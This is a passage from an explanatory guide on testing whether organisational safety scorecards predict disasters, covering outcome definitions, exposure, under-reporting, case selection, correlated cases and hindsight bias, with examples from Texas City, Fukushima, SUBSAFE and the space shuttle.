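BP then formed an outside panel on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, and the panel's report explained why the injury rate had been so misleading (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one worker at a time. Major process accidents have causes such as leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, and preventing them takes sound design, inspection, working alarms and well-trained operators. BP had a relatively effective system for managing personal safety hazards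 and took its improving injury rates as a sign that it also had process hazards under control.

The panel said BP was not alone in this. The Chemical Safety Board also criticised OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, for focusing inspections on sites with high injury rates and giving too little attention to rarer catastrophes.

Injuries and disasters are therefore different outcomes, and a scorecard that predicts one needs a separate test for the other. Items on seat belts and protective equipment might predict injuries well but be no use for spotting an overfilled tower. Refineries with few injuries may still have fewer explosions on average, which we can't determine from a single refinery. But anyone who uses injuries as a stand-in for disasters has to show that the two are correlated in the industry they are scoring.

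The case also explains some of the wording in the invented definition. If the definition counted only deaths among the company's own employees, it would count none from the Texas City explosion. If it counted every fatal accident, the refinery would have been a failure case before the tower overflowed, because a contractor had died in a fall there in May 2004.

### Exposure

An organisation that does more hazardous work has more chances to have an accident. Suppose companies M and N carry out the same kind of operation:

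| | Incidents | Operations | Incidents per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company M | 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Company N | 4 | 10,000 | 0.4 |

N has twice as many incidents as M, but M's incident rate is five times as high as N's. In a test that used raw counts, M would look like the safer company, so a scorecard that correctly gave M the lower total would appear wrong.

Rates based on so few incidents are still unreliable. If the two companies were equally safe, each of the six incidents would have a 1 in 11 chance of happening at M, because M carried out 1,000 of the 11,000 operations. M would then have at least two of the six about 10% of the time. So the table is weak evidence that M is more dangerous.

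The inspector also has to choose what to divide the number of failures by. Hours worked are a natural choice for injuries, and Morantz used them for mines. She also dropped the 28% of mine-quarters in which a mine reported no production or no hours, because accidents at an idle mine probably have different causes. Hours are less suitable for an accident like the one at Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board calls start-up an especially hazardous period, so a plant that starts up every month has more opportunities for that accident than one that starts up once a year, even if both run for 8,000 hours.

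Exposure matters even when the outcome is recorded only as yes or no. A plant that was shut for most of the two years may have a clean record only because it hardly ran, so the invented definition excludes it.

### When good reporting looks like bad safety

Dividing by exposure doesn't correct for unreported incidents. US mines show how large this problem can be. Rules known as Part 50 require mine operators to report accidents, injuries and illnesses to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). MSHA's guidance also requires employment data, so anyone can calculate a rate, but it will be accurate only if operators report their incidents fully and correctly.

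Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago tried to match each workers' compensation case among Illinois mining employees from 2001 to 2013 to a Part 50 report. They found a match for 1,923 of 5,653 cases, or 34%, according to UIC Today's *Majority of mining-related injuries and illness in Illinois go unreported*. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting* (2016) gives the match rate as 43% for acute injuries and 6% for chronic injuries and illnesses.

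If one mine reported all its injuries and another reported 34% of its injuries, the second could have 2.9 times as many injuries and still have the same official record. If it had 2.5 times as many, its record would look better than the first mine's.

The exact share is uncertain because the researchers counted a case as unreported whenever they couldn't find a match. Compensation records are also incomplete. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison in six states where compensation systems missed over 180,000 injuries that kept workers off work, and the main federal survey missed almost 340,000. About 69,000 were in neither. Still, official audits seem to miss many unreported cases. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Accuracy and Completeness of Nonfatal Injury and Illness Reporting* (2013) found that MSHA's own inspections and audits pointed to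 under-reporting of 5 to 9%, while matching against compensation records revealed more.

Under-reporting can distort the ranking of mines when it varies between them, and some mines have more reason to under-report or less ability to report. According to a federal audit described in *Agency Says Mine Injuries Underreported* (Claims Journal, 2014), high injury rates can raise a mine's compensation costs and attract enforcement. In Illinois the smallest companies had the lowest reporting rates, and one of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2018) that small mines might lack resources or established safety programmes. If so, lacking a safety programme could make a mine's record look better because fewer of its injuries would be reported.

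Morantz found a similar pattern when she compared union and non-union mines, using data on 2,645 mines from 1993 to 2010. She adjusted for differences such as mine size, age and productivity. "Traumatic" injuries include all deaths and injuries such as fractures, burns and amputations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | Over 25% more |
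| All injuries | Slightly more, or no clear difference, depending on the model |
| Traumatic injuries | 14 to 32% fewer |
| Deaths | 29 to 83% fewer |

Union mines look better the harder an injury is to hide or dispute. Morantz concludes that reporting practices probably differ, for example because non-union miners fear reprisals, and mentions that some unions may encourage exaggerated claims. Some of the difference in non-traumatic injuries may also be real. She couldn't adjust for miners' demographics, and if union miners were older, they might have had more injuries that build up over time. Under any of these explanations, testing a scorecard against all injuries could lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it against deaths.

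Scorecards are especially vulnerable to reporting bias because they usually reward reporting. Item 5 in the invented example gives a point if staff can report concerns anonymously. If that leads staff to report more of the injuries that occur, plants with the point will have worse injury records, and the item will appear harmful.

Raising the severity threshold usually means that records capture a larger share of cases. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites a national survey in which 35.9% of injured workers received compensation, compared with 80% of those whose injuries kept them off work for more than a week. But in the Illinois study, Part 50 did poorly at capturing cases that were severe, complex or slow to settle.

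Official statistics can miss even deaths, the hardest outcome to hide. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes an Australian comparison with coroners' records from 1989 to 1992, in which a third of work deaths were missing from the records of both the safety authorities and the compensation agencies. It also cites a study from Catalonia that found 69 people who had died within a year of a serious work injury but did not appear in the statistics. Counting them raised the number of deaths by 8.2%. The invented definition therefore uses coroners' records and a 12-month limit.

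### Near misses as a substitute

Fatal accidents are so rare that the inspector could wait a decade for one among ten companies. If each company has three large leaks a year, the inspector will have 60 to study after two years, which makes leaks an attractive test of the scorecard.

Frequency alone doesn't make an event a good substitute for a rare accident, since BP's injury rate also measured frequent events. A near miss should be an early stage of the accident that the inspector cares about. At Texas City, for example, operators filled the tower involved in the explosion beyond the range of its level transmitter in over three-quarters of start-ups during the previous five years. In nearly half of start-ups, the level stayed out of range for more than an hour. The drum and stack system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents.

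The count also shouldn't depend on how willing people are to report. BP did not record three of those eight incidents in any database and investigated only two as safety incidents. The independent panel thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting of near misses across its US refineries. Near misses are particularly easy to leave out, since nobody is hurt and nobody files a claim. Operators didn't report the high tower levels either, but the refinery's computers had stored them. An inspector would do better to count events from instrument data like this than from reports.

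Even an accurate count of near misses could be misleading if they turn into disasters more often at some plants than at others. Suppose one plant has ten large leaks a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, and another has four, each with a 1 in 200 chance because its offices are next to the equipment. The second plant has fewer leaks but twice the yearly risk of a fatal one, about 2% compared with 1%. Testing the scorecard against leaks would also undervalue item 8, the emergency rehearsal, which does nothing to prevent a leak but might save lives after one.

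The best justification for counting near misses such as leaks as failures would be data from a large industry showing that plants with more of them later have more fatal accidents. The rise in leaks at Texas City fits that idea, but a single failure can't establish it. Without such data, an inspector can still test whether the scorecard predicts leaks, and should describe the result as a test on leaks.

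### Counting the outcome as an item

Many companies include past accidents in the scorecard itself. EHS Today's *The Safety Scorecard* (2001) describes a trend towards combining the accident record with audit scores and staff surveys. Procter & Gamble used both an incident rate and an audit-like rating. Navistar, a truck manufacturer, used eight measures, none of them a safety practice, including its lost-time case rate and disability costs.

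A manager may find this a handy summary of how things are going. But if the same accidents count in both the scorecard and the outcome, the score partly records what it is meant to predict. This can raise the AUC without making the scorecard any better at predicting accidents. For example, if the invented scorecard had an eleventh item, "no fatal accident on record", scored after the two years were over, all six comparison cases would gain a point and none of the failure cases would. The AUC would rise from 0.82 to 0.89. If the item were worth five points, every failure case would score below every comparison case and the AUC would be a perfect 1.

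The overlap can be harder to notice. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. An item such as "no serious safety violations in the past three years" would give the refinery 0 because of the explosion, if the rater used records from after it. The evidence for every item therefore has to stop at the scoring date. (Raters who know what happened can bring the outcome back in through their judgements, even when the records are clean.)

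It is fair to use accidents from before the scoring date to predict later ones. Morantz, for instance, adjusted for each mine's injuries in the previous year. An item like "no fatal accident in the five years before the scoring date" may even predict better than any of the practices. But it isn't a practice, and a company that lacks the point can only earn it by waiting. The inspector should test past accidents alone, the ten practices alone, and then both together, to see whether scoring the practices improves on predictions made from past accidents.

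## Selecting past cases and counting how many are independent

Once failure is defined, the inspector can choose which companies to score. The sample needs comparison cases, because disasters alone can't validate a scorecard, however many are included. Famous disasters are the easiest to find because investigators have published long reports on them.

### Why disasters alone can't validate a score

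Barkett and colleagues conclude that in all three disasters they studied, safety functions had lost practical independence from the pressure to produce. If the inspector makes independent safety review an item and scores the three organisations on it, all three get 0, so the item has a sensitivity of 100%. An item that hardly any organisation could satisfy, such as "no project has missed a deadline in ten years", would probably have the same sensitivity.

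A problem found in failed organisations, such as the schedule pressure in Taylor and colleagues' twelve events, may also have been present in every organisation that did not fail. Without comparison cases, the inspector can't calculate a checklist item's specificity or an AUC.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the disasters for their unusually full records, and that the cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often that drift ends in failure. They also note that organisations that have not failed withhold this kind of documentation, which makes comparison cases hard to score. The inspector can reduce the problem by preferring items whose evidence exists for every plant, such as licence applications and routine inspection reports.

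### Drawing the sample

The inspector can avoid relying on whichever accidents come to mind by working through four steps:

1. Define the population. This could be every plant on the regulator's register that held more than a set quantity of hazardous material on 1 January of any even-numbered year from 2000 to 2018. The inspector uses the register as it stood on each date, because today's register omits plants that have since closed, perhaps after an accident.
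2. List the failures by a rule. The inspector searches the coroners' and regulator's records for every plant that had a fatal accident in the two years after one of those dates. If there are too many to score, the inspector draws some at random.
3. Draw the comparison cases. For each failure case, the inspector picks at random from plants on the same register that ran a similar process, had similar operating hours and start-ups over the previous two years, and had no fatal accident in the next two. The rater scores both plants as they were on the register date.
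4. Keep every case. If a plant's records turn out to be thin, the rater codes the gaps as "unknown", and the inspector doesn't swap the plant for a better documented one.

Fixed dates stop the inspector from picking, after each accident, the moment when the company looked worst. The definition of failure excludes plants that ran for less than 18 of the 24 months. This rule should apply only to comparison cases, because a plant that explodes in the third month may never run again.

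Comparison cases should be matched to the failure cases on hazard, period and exposure, but not on safety management. If the inspector also matched plants on the number of safety staff, the two groups would have more similar practices, and the scorecard would look worse than it is.

Adding comparison cases helps when failures are rare, but the benefit is limited. If scores vary equally in both groups, the variance of the difference between the group averages is proportional to 1/(number of failures) + 1/(number of comparisons). With six failures, going from 6 comparison cases to 24 cuts this variance by 37.5%, and adding any number more could not cut it by more than half.

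The first two steps count all the failures in a known population, so they also supply the base rate, which can't be calculated from the sample itself. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* makes the same point about medical studies that recruit people with a disease separately from people without it.

### Notorious failures and admired organisations

A common alternative is to compare a notorious failure with an organisation that has a reputation for safety. *Reflections on safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares NASA's loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* with the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme to draw lessons for AI developers. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to explain an idea, but it would be far too easy a test of a scorecard.

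In the invented example, the AUC across all twelve cases is 0.82. If the inspector kept only the three failure cases with the lowest totals (2, 3 and 4) and the three comparison cases with the highest (8, 9 and 9), the AUC would be a perfect 1. Choosing cases by reputation can have a similar effect, because an organisation may be admired partly for having the practices on the list, and a failure case with a total of 8, like company F, is less memorable.

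Organisations with good safety records can also show the same weaknesses as those that failed. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that reviews of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found complacency fostered by past success, with people starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Barkett and colleagues identify false assurance from past success as one of the mechanisms behind *Challenger*. A rater at the end of 1985 might therefore have marked down both NASA and SUBSAFE on this point, although the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

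Medical researchers have measured how much this kind of selection inflates accuracy. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags someone with the disease divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. The inspector's scorecard flagged four failure cases and missed two. It flagged one comparison case and cleared five, so its ratio is (4/2) / (1/5) = 10.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, analysed 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests. They estimated how much each design flaw multiplied the odds ratio. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria. The right-hand column below adds the equivalent mistake with a scorecard.

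| Shortcoming | Factor (95% confidence interval) | Equivalent mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing patients with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | Comparing famous disasters with admired organisations |
| Confirming positive and negative results by different methods | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | Searching harder for accidents at flagged companies |
| Not describing the criteria for the test | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | Scoring items without a written rule |
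| Not describing the population | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | Not saying which companies were eligible |
| Judging who has the disease with knowledge of the test result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | Deciding whether a death counts after seeing the company's score |

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* discusses this work alongside a later analysis by Rutjes and colleagues (2006), which covered 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. Rutjes and colleagues found that the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies did this, so the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37. The effect was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol, which is more like a scorecard. The odds ratio was also 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2) in studies that collected data retrospectively and 1.5 times as high (1.0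 to 2.1) in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively.

This inflation doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* reports an odds ratio of 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four whose controls had other diseases, the opposite of the usual pattern, but the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change after removing four studies with separate control groups. However, the remaining five gave an odds ratio anywhere from 69 to 1,130, so this comparison could hardly have ruled out a threefold effect. Across the wider literature, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that such designs affect accuracy.

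Suppose the inspector had chosen the twelve cases by reputation and this tripled the odds ratio. The true ratio would be about 3.3. If specificity stayed at 83%, sensitivity would be 40% instead of 67%, and at the 2% base rate a flagged company's risk would be 4.7% instead of 7.5%. The odds ratio could be inflated by more or less for organisations than for medical tests.

Sampling failures and comparison cases separately doesn't inflate sensitivity or specificity if the inspector draws both groups at random from the same population, as in the four steps. Both estimates will then be right on average.

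### A matched pair: Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

The smallest sample with a comparison case is one pair. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed struck several nuclear plants in Japan. Reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down, while the plant at Onagawa shut down safely. *Onagawa* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014) compares the two plants and attributes the difference to their operators' safety cultures.

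| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | TEPCO | Tohoku Electric |
| Distance from the epicentre | About 183 km | 123 km |
| Height of the tsunami | 13.1 m | 14.3 m |
| Elevation of the reactor buildings | 10 m | 14.7 m |

The comparison controls for several factors. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and met a higher wave, so a more severe natural hazard can't explain why Daiichi did worse. The plants also had the same regulator and similar types of reactor. Ryu and Meshkati say that their dates of operation were similar too, but they also report that TEPCO was preparing the Daiichi site in 1967 and Tohoku Electric broke ground at Onagawa in 1980. Thirteen more years of tsunami research might have made some difference.

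Elevation is the obvious remaining explanation. The wave was 3.1 metres higher than the ground at Daiichi and 0.4 metres lower than the ground at Onagawa. Ryu and Meshkati see elevation as a result of safety culture. Tohoku Electric's early surveys found that tsunamis in the region had averaged about 3 metres, and it built Onagawa at almost five times that height. One of its vice-presidents, Yanosuke Hirai, was adamant about protecting plants against natural disasters. At Daiichi, TEPCO removed 25 metres from a 35-metre natural seawall, which saved construction costs and made it easier to move equipment.

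TEPCO also had engineering reasons for building low. According to AIChE's *Profits over Safety Culture at Fukushima, Explains Report* (2015), TEPCO wanted to build on solid bedrock, which it had found 10 metres above sea level, and to keep the reactors close to the seawater that cooled them. But Tohoku Electric reached bedrock by placing its reactors below ground level, and kept its natural seawall. This supports the view that TEPCO had a choice.

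Even so, it made that choice more than four decades before the tsunami. A rater scoring both companies on 1 January 2010 would have assessed the practices of managers who inherited their sites. Those practices may have differed as well. Ryu and Meshkati report that Tohoku Electric kept updating its tsunami estimates while TEPCO responded to new research with delaying tactics. One pair of companies isn't enough to separate the effect of the recent practices from that of the old decision about where to build.

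Luck also affected the outcomes. *Successful Cold Shutdown of Onagawa* (Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata, 2014) describes a toppled oil tank, short-circuited switchgear and flooding inside a reactor auxiliary building. With the same scores for both companies, the inspector might have had two failures and no comparison if the wave at Onagawa had been a metre higher, or no failure at all if the wave at Daiichi had stayed below 10 metres.

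TEPCO also ran a third plant, Fukushima Daini, which complicates the explanation based on culture. The earthquake and tsunami damaged the plant, but its operators improvised and brought all four reactors to cold shutdown. TEPCO therefore counts as one failure case if the unit is the company, but provides both a failure case and a comparison case if the unit is the plant.

Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station*, a longer version adapted from a term paper, call safety culture the "root-cause" of the two plants' different fates. A single pair can't support so strong a conclusion, because any two organisations differ in many ways. Suppose that ten checklist items have nothing to do with accidents and that each is present at half of all plants, independently of the others. The chance that at least one item is present at the surviving plant and absent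 at the failed one is 94%. The failed plant will have the lower total 41% of the time. With six independent pairs, the chance that the failed plant has the lower total in every pair is about 1 in 200.

### Which submarines count

The choice of unit can change a safety programme's record. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. That one, the USS *Scorpion*, did not have SUBSAFE certification when it sank in 1968. The record since 1963 therefore shows no non-combat losses if the unit is a certified submarine, and one if it is any submarine.

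Other definitions give other totals. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the number of submarines lost by accident depends on how people count them. His list gives these results for the period since SUBSAFE began:

| What counts as a loss | Number | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| A certified submarine sinks | 0 | None |
| Any submarine in commission sinks | 1 | *Scorpion* |
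| As above, or a submarine sinks before commissioning or after decommissioning | 3 | Adds *Guitarro* and *Bugara* |
| As above, or damage ends a submarine's service | 6 | Adds *Chopper*, *Bonefish* and *Miami* |

The right definition of a failure depends on what the scorecard claims to predict. SUBSAFE exists to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, and other programmes deal with fire, so counting the *Miami*, which a shipyard worker set on fire, against SUBSAFE would be unfair. But a scorecard that claimed to predict serious submarine accidents in general would have to include it.

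*Scorpion* is harder to classify, because people use it to support opposite claims. *Reflections on safety* attributes the submarine's loss to the lack of certification. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. Cox reports that neither official investigation definitively established the cause, so both accounts may be too confident.

An inspector who wants to know whether certified submarines sink less often can count *Scorpion* as a loss in the uncertified group without knowing why it sank. The inspector also needs to know how many submarines were in each group and how long they spent at sea. Without those numbers, one loss in the uncertified group and none in the certified group can't show whether the loss rates differed.

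Comparing the Navy with its own past avoids that problem, but the result depends on which years are used as the baseline. Sullivan's sixteen losses in 48 years average one every three years, which would mean about 13 more between 1963 and his testimony in 2003. But submarines had already become safer before SUBSAFE began. Cox lists three that sank in commission between 1946 and the start of the programme, or about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about seven more by 2003. It lost one, which is still a striking improvement, though better designs and other safety programmes could account for some of it.

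### When two cases are worth less than two

NASA's losses of *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 may not be fully independent failure cases. They were separate accidents with different physical causes, but the same agency ran the same shuttle programme both times. The board that investigated *Columbia* traced its organisational causes to the programme's "history and culture", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. In Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*, one board member said, "It didn't get fixed last time". If the same organisational problems persisted, scoring NASA again in 2003 would partly repeat the evidence from 1986.

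The two investigations also had an analyst in common. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalization of deviance" from her study of *Challenger*. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that she later wrote most of the chapter of the *Columbia* report that compares the two accidents. A rater who relied on these accounts would find the same problems in both cases partly because the same person had looked for them, though NASA may well have repeated its mistakes.

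Cases can be related in other ways:

- They may involve the same company, as with Texas City, which is one of several BP accidents.
- They may have the same regulator, like Daiichi and Onagawa.
- They may depend on the same contractor, which AI developers sometimes do too.

Published analyses can overlap in the same way. Barkett et al. and Kroll et al. both draw on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

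Dividing a case into smaller units doesn't create more independent evidence. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and the inspector could use the 133 that returned safely as comparison cases for the two that didn't. But nearly all of the 133 would have scores similar to those two, because the same organisation ran them all.

### The effective number of cases

Statisticians have a formula for how much related cases are worth. Suppose there are n cases in groups of m, that scores have variance σ², and that any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. Scores in different groups are unrelated. The total of one group then has variance

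mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

For independent cases it would be σ² divided by their number. So the n related cases give as precise an average as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Twelve cases in pairs with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 12/1.5, or eight. Larger groups and higher correlations reduce the number further:

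| Twelve cases in groups of | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.4 | 2 |

With so few cases, the inspector can't estimate ρ well and should try several values. A significance test that treats the twelve cases as independent will usually make the result look more certain than it is.

The formula applies to related cases on the same side of the comparison, such as two accidents at one company. It doesn't apply to a failure case and its matched comparison, where correlation is useful because it reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. That variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it compared with uncorrelated scores. It therefore helps that Daiichi and Onagawa had the same regulator, although ten pairs from that regulator would still provide little evidence about plants in other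 countries.

### Dealing with related cases

The simplest remedy is to use one case per organisation. The inspector needs a rule for choosing it, such as taking the first accident or drawing one at random. Picking the best-documented accident would bring back the selection problem. Using one case per organisation also discards information. Twelve cases, two from each of six organisations, would be reduced to six, although with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair they hold as much information as eight independent cases.

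Analysing the data by cluster keeps all the cases. The inspector records each case's parent company, regulator, main contractors and investigator, and puts related cases in the same cluster. A computer then draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many clusters as the original sample, and calculates the AUC from the cases in them. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the AUC depends on which clusters were in the sample. If there are only three or four clusters, even this estimate of the uncertainty will be poor.

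A harder test is to hold out whole industries. If the twelve cases come from four industries, the inspector can settle the items and cut-off using three, test the scorecard on the fourth, and repeat this with each industry held out in turn. Companies in one industry often share regulators and suppliers and learn from the same accident reports, so a scorecard can do well on new companies there and fail elsewhere. The items also have to be derived without using cases from the held-out industry. For example, anyone testing the expectations that Taylor and colleagues derived from twelve major events should use an industry that none of those events came from. A poor result could mean that the scorecard never worked or that the held-out industry has different hazards, so the inspector should also check whether each item makes sense there.

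### Copying between organisations

Organisations with different owners and regulators may still not be independent if they copy each other. Suppose six comparison companies bought the same safety manual from one consultant, and it earned each of them points on the same four checklist items. Those points would count one consultant's judgement six times. If the companies avoided accidents for some other reason, all four items would wrongly look protective.

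Copying can also link failure cases to comparison cases. Sullivan says the loss of *Challenger* added impetus to the Navy's review of SUBSAFE, and that the Navy's annual safety training covers the accident. NASA and the Navy began a formal exchange of safety practices in August 2002. In January 2003, 40 Navy staff spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center, and *Columbia* broke up a few weeks later. Later that year, the Navy hosted 45 senior NASA managers for a seminar on the decision to launch *Challenger*.

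A rater who compared NASA in 1986 with the Navy in 1990 could therefore give the Navy credit for lessons from NASA's disaster. The practices would appear to distinguish the safe organisation from the unsafe one, even though the Navy might have adopted some of them only because *Challenger* had exploded. Scoring both organisations as they were just before the accident removes this problem. To account for copying that happened before the accident, the inspector can record when and from whom each company adopted a practice, and put companies that used the same template in one cluster.

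## Scoring past cases without using knowledge of the outcome

The inspector now has twelve companies and a scoring date for each. But a rater who knows that company A had a fatal accident and company K did not may give A less credit for the same evidence. This effect, called outcome leakage, makes a scorecard look better at predicting accidents than it is.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

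In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on students in Israel (reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003). Each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Fischhoff told some students nothing about the ending and told the rest that one of the four had happened, though this was usually false.

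Students who had heard no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the difference was still 9.2 points. Telling a rater to ignore the accident may therefore not help much.

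The outcome students believed also changed which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave a relevance of 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. Knowing the outcome of a past case can likewise lead a scorer to give an ambiguous memo more weight.

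Replications of the study have had mixed results. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The exact figures from 1975 therefore deserve little weight.

Scoring a safety practice is closer to judging a decision than to estimating a probability, and the evidence that knowing the outcome biases people is stronger for judging decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain had a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this case twice, far apart in the questionnaire,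 once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. Across seven such pairs, they rated the decision 0.7 points higher on average when the treatment worked. Seven students said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the bias too.

Baron and Hershey concede that it can be reasonable to consider the outcome, because a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when we know nothing else about it. They ruled out this justification in another experiment by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker could have had no hidden information. Students still rated the choice about 10 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the gamble won. Even a reasonable inference from the outcome makes a validation test circular. A rater who marks a practice as absent because the plant exploded is using the outcome that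 the score is supposed to predict.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made it. Among those who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, though the confidence interval was wide (0.21 to 1.08).

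Knowing the outcome biases experts too. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports a study in which 112 practising anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The anaesthetists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, so a checklist item with a precise evidence rule should leave less room for bias.

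A shift of this size could make a worthless scorecard look excellent. Suppose that ten unrelated practices are each present at half of all companies, whether or not they go on to have an accident, so the true AUC is 0.5. If raters who know the outcomes credit each practice to 35% of the failure cases and 65% of the comparison cases, the measured AUC rises to about 0.92. If only three practices leave room for judgement and the rest stay at 50%, it rises to about 0.66.

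### Witnesses who know the outcome

Hiding the outcome from the rater isn't enough if the people who supplied the evidence already knew it. Staw's *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (working paper 1974, journal article 1975) suggests that descriptions of an organisation can depend on its results. Staw had groups of students work on a financial puzzle for 30 minutes, then told some groups at random that they had done well and others that they had done badly. According to McElroy's *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (1979), members of the groups told they had done well described themselves, their colleagues and the group more favourably, although those groups had not performed significantly better.

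McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, repeated Staw's experiment with both new groups and groups of students who had worked together for 12 weeks, because people who had just met might have had little except the feedback to judge by. The new groups almost exactly reproduced Staw's result. In the established groups, shared history offset the effect of the feedback less than the researchers had expected.

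Rosenzweig (2007) argues that the same thing happens to descriptions of real companies. People tend to think well of a company's less tangible qualities when profits are high, and to judge those qualities less favourably when profits fall. Many supposed causes of performance are therefore better understood as results of it. A magazine profile that praises a chemical company's open culture after ten years without a serious accident could be an example.

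Unlike Staw's participants, whose feedback was assigned at random, staff can learn something true from an explosion, such as that an alarm they trusted didn't work. Interviews after an accident may therefore be more accurate than interviews before it. Post-accident interviews still can't be used in the scores, because staff at the comparison companies had no explosion to learn from.

### When the records are unequal

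Comparison cases usually have thinner records than failure cases, and sometimes there is little more than brochures and annual reports. As Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well.

"No evidence found" therefore means different things in the two groups. Suppose that half of the companies in each group have a certain practice. If a company has it, the rater finds proof 90% of the time in the records of a failure case but only 30% of the time in those of a comparison case. With 100 companies in each group, the results would be:

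| | Failure cases | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Has the practice, rater finds proof | 45 | 15 |
| Has the practice, rater finds no proof | 5 | 35 |
| Lacks the practice | 50 | 50 |
| Share of "no evidence found" that lack the practice | 91% | 59% |

If all ten items work like this and "no evidence found" scores 0, failure cases average 4.5 points and comparison cases 1.5. The AUC is then about 0.06, and the companies that had fatal accidents look far safer than the comparison companies, although the two groups are equally well run.

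Accepting brochures as evidence can cause the opposite error. If the comparison companies' brochures describe 80% of the practices, whether or not the companies have them, the comparison cases average 8 points and the AUC is about 0.96. The same useless scorecard can therefore look worse than chance or nearly perfect, depending on what counts as evidence.

An inquiry report may also omit a practice that worked, because its investigators were looking for faults. If the report doesn't mention a practice, the rater should score the item as 0 only after checking a record that would have shown the practice if it existed, and otherwise code it as "unknown". Comparing the number of unknown items in each group shows how unequal the records are.

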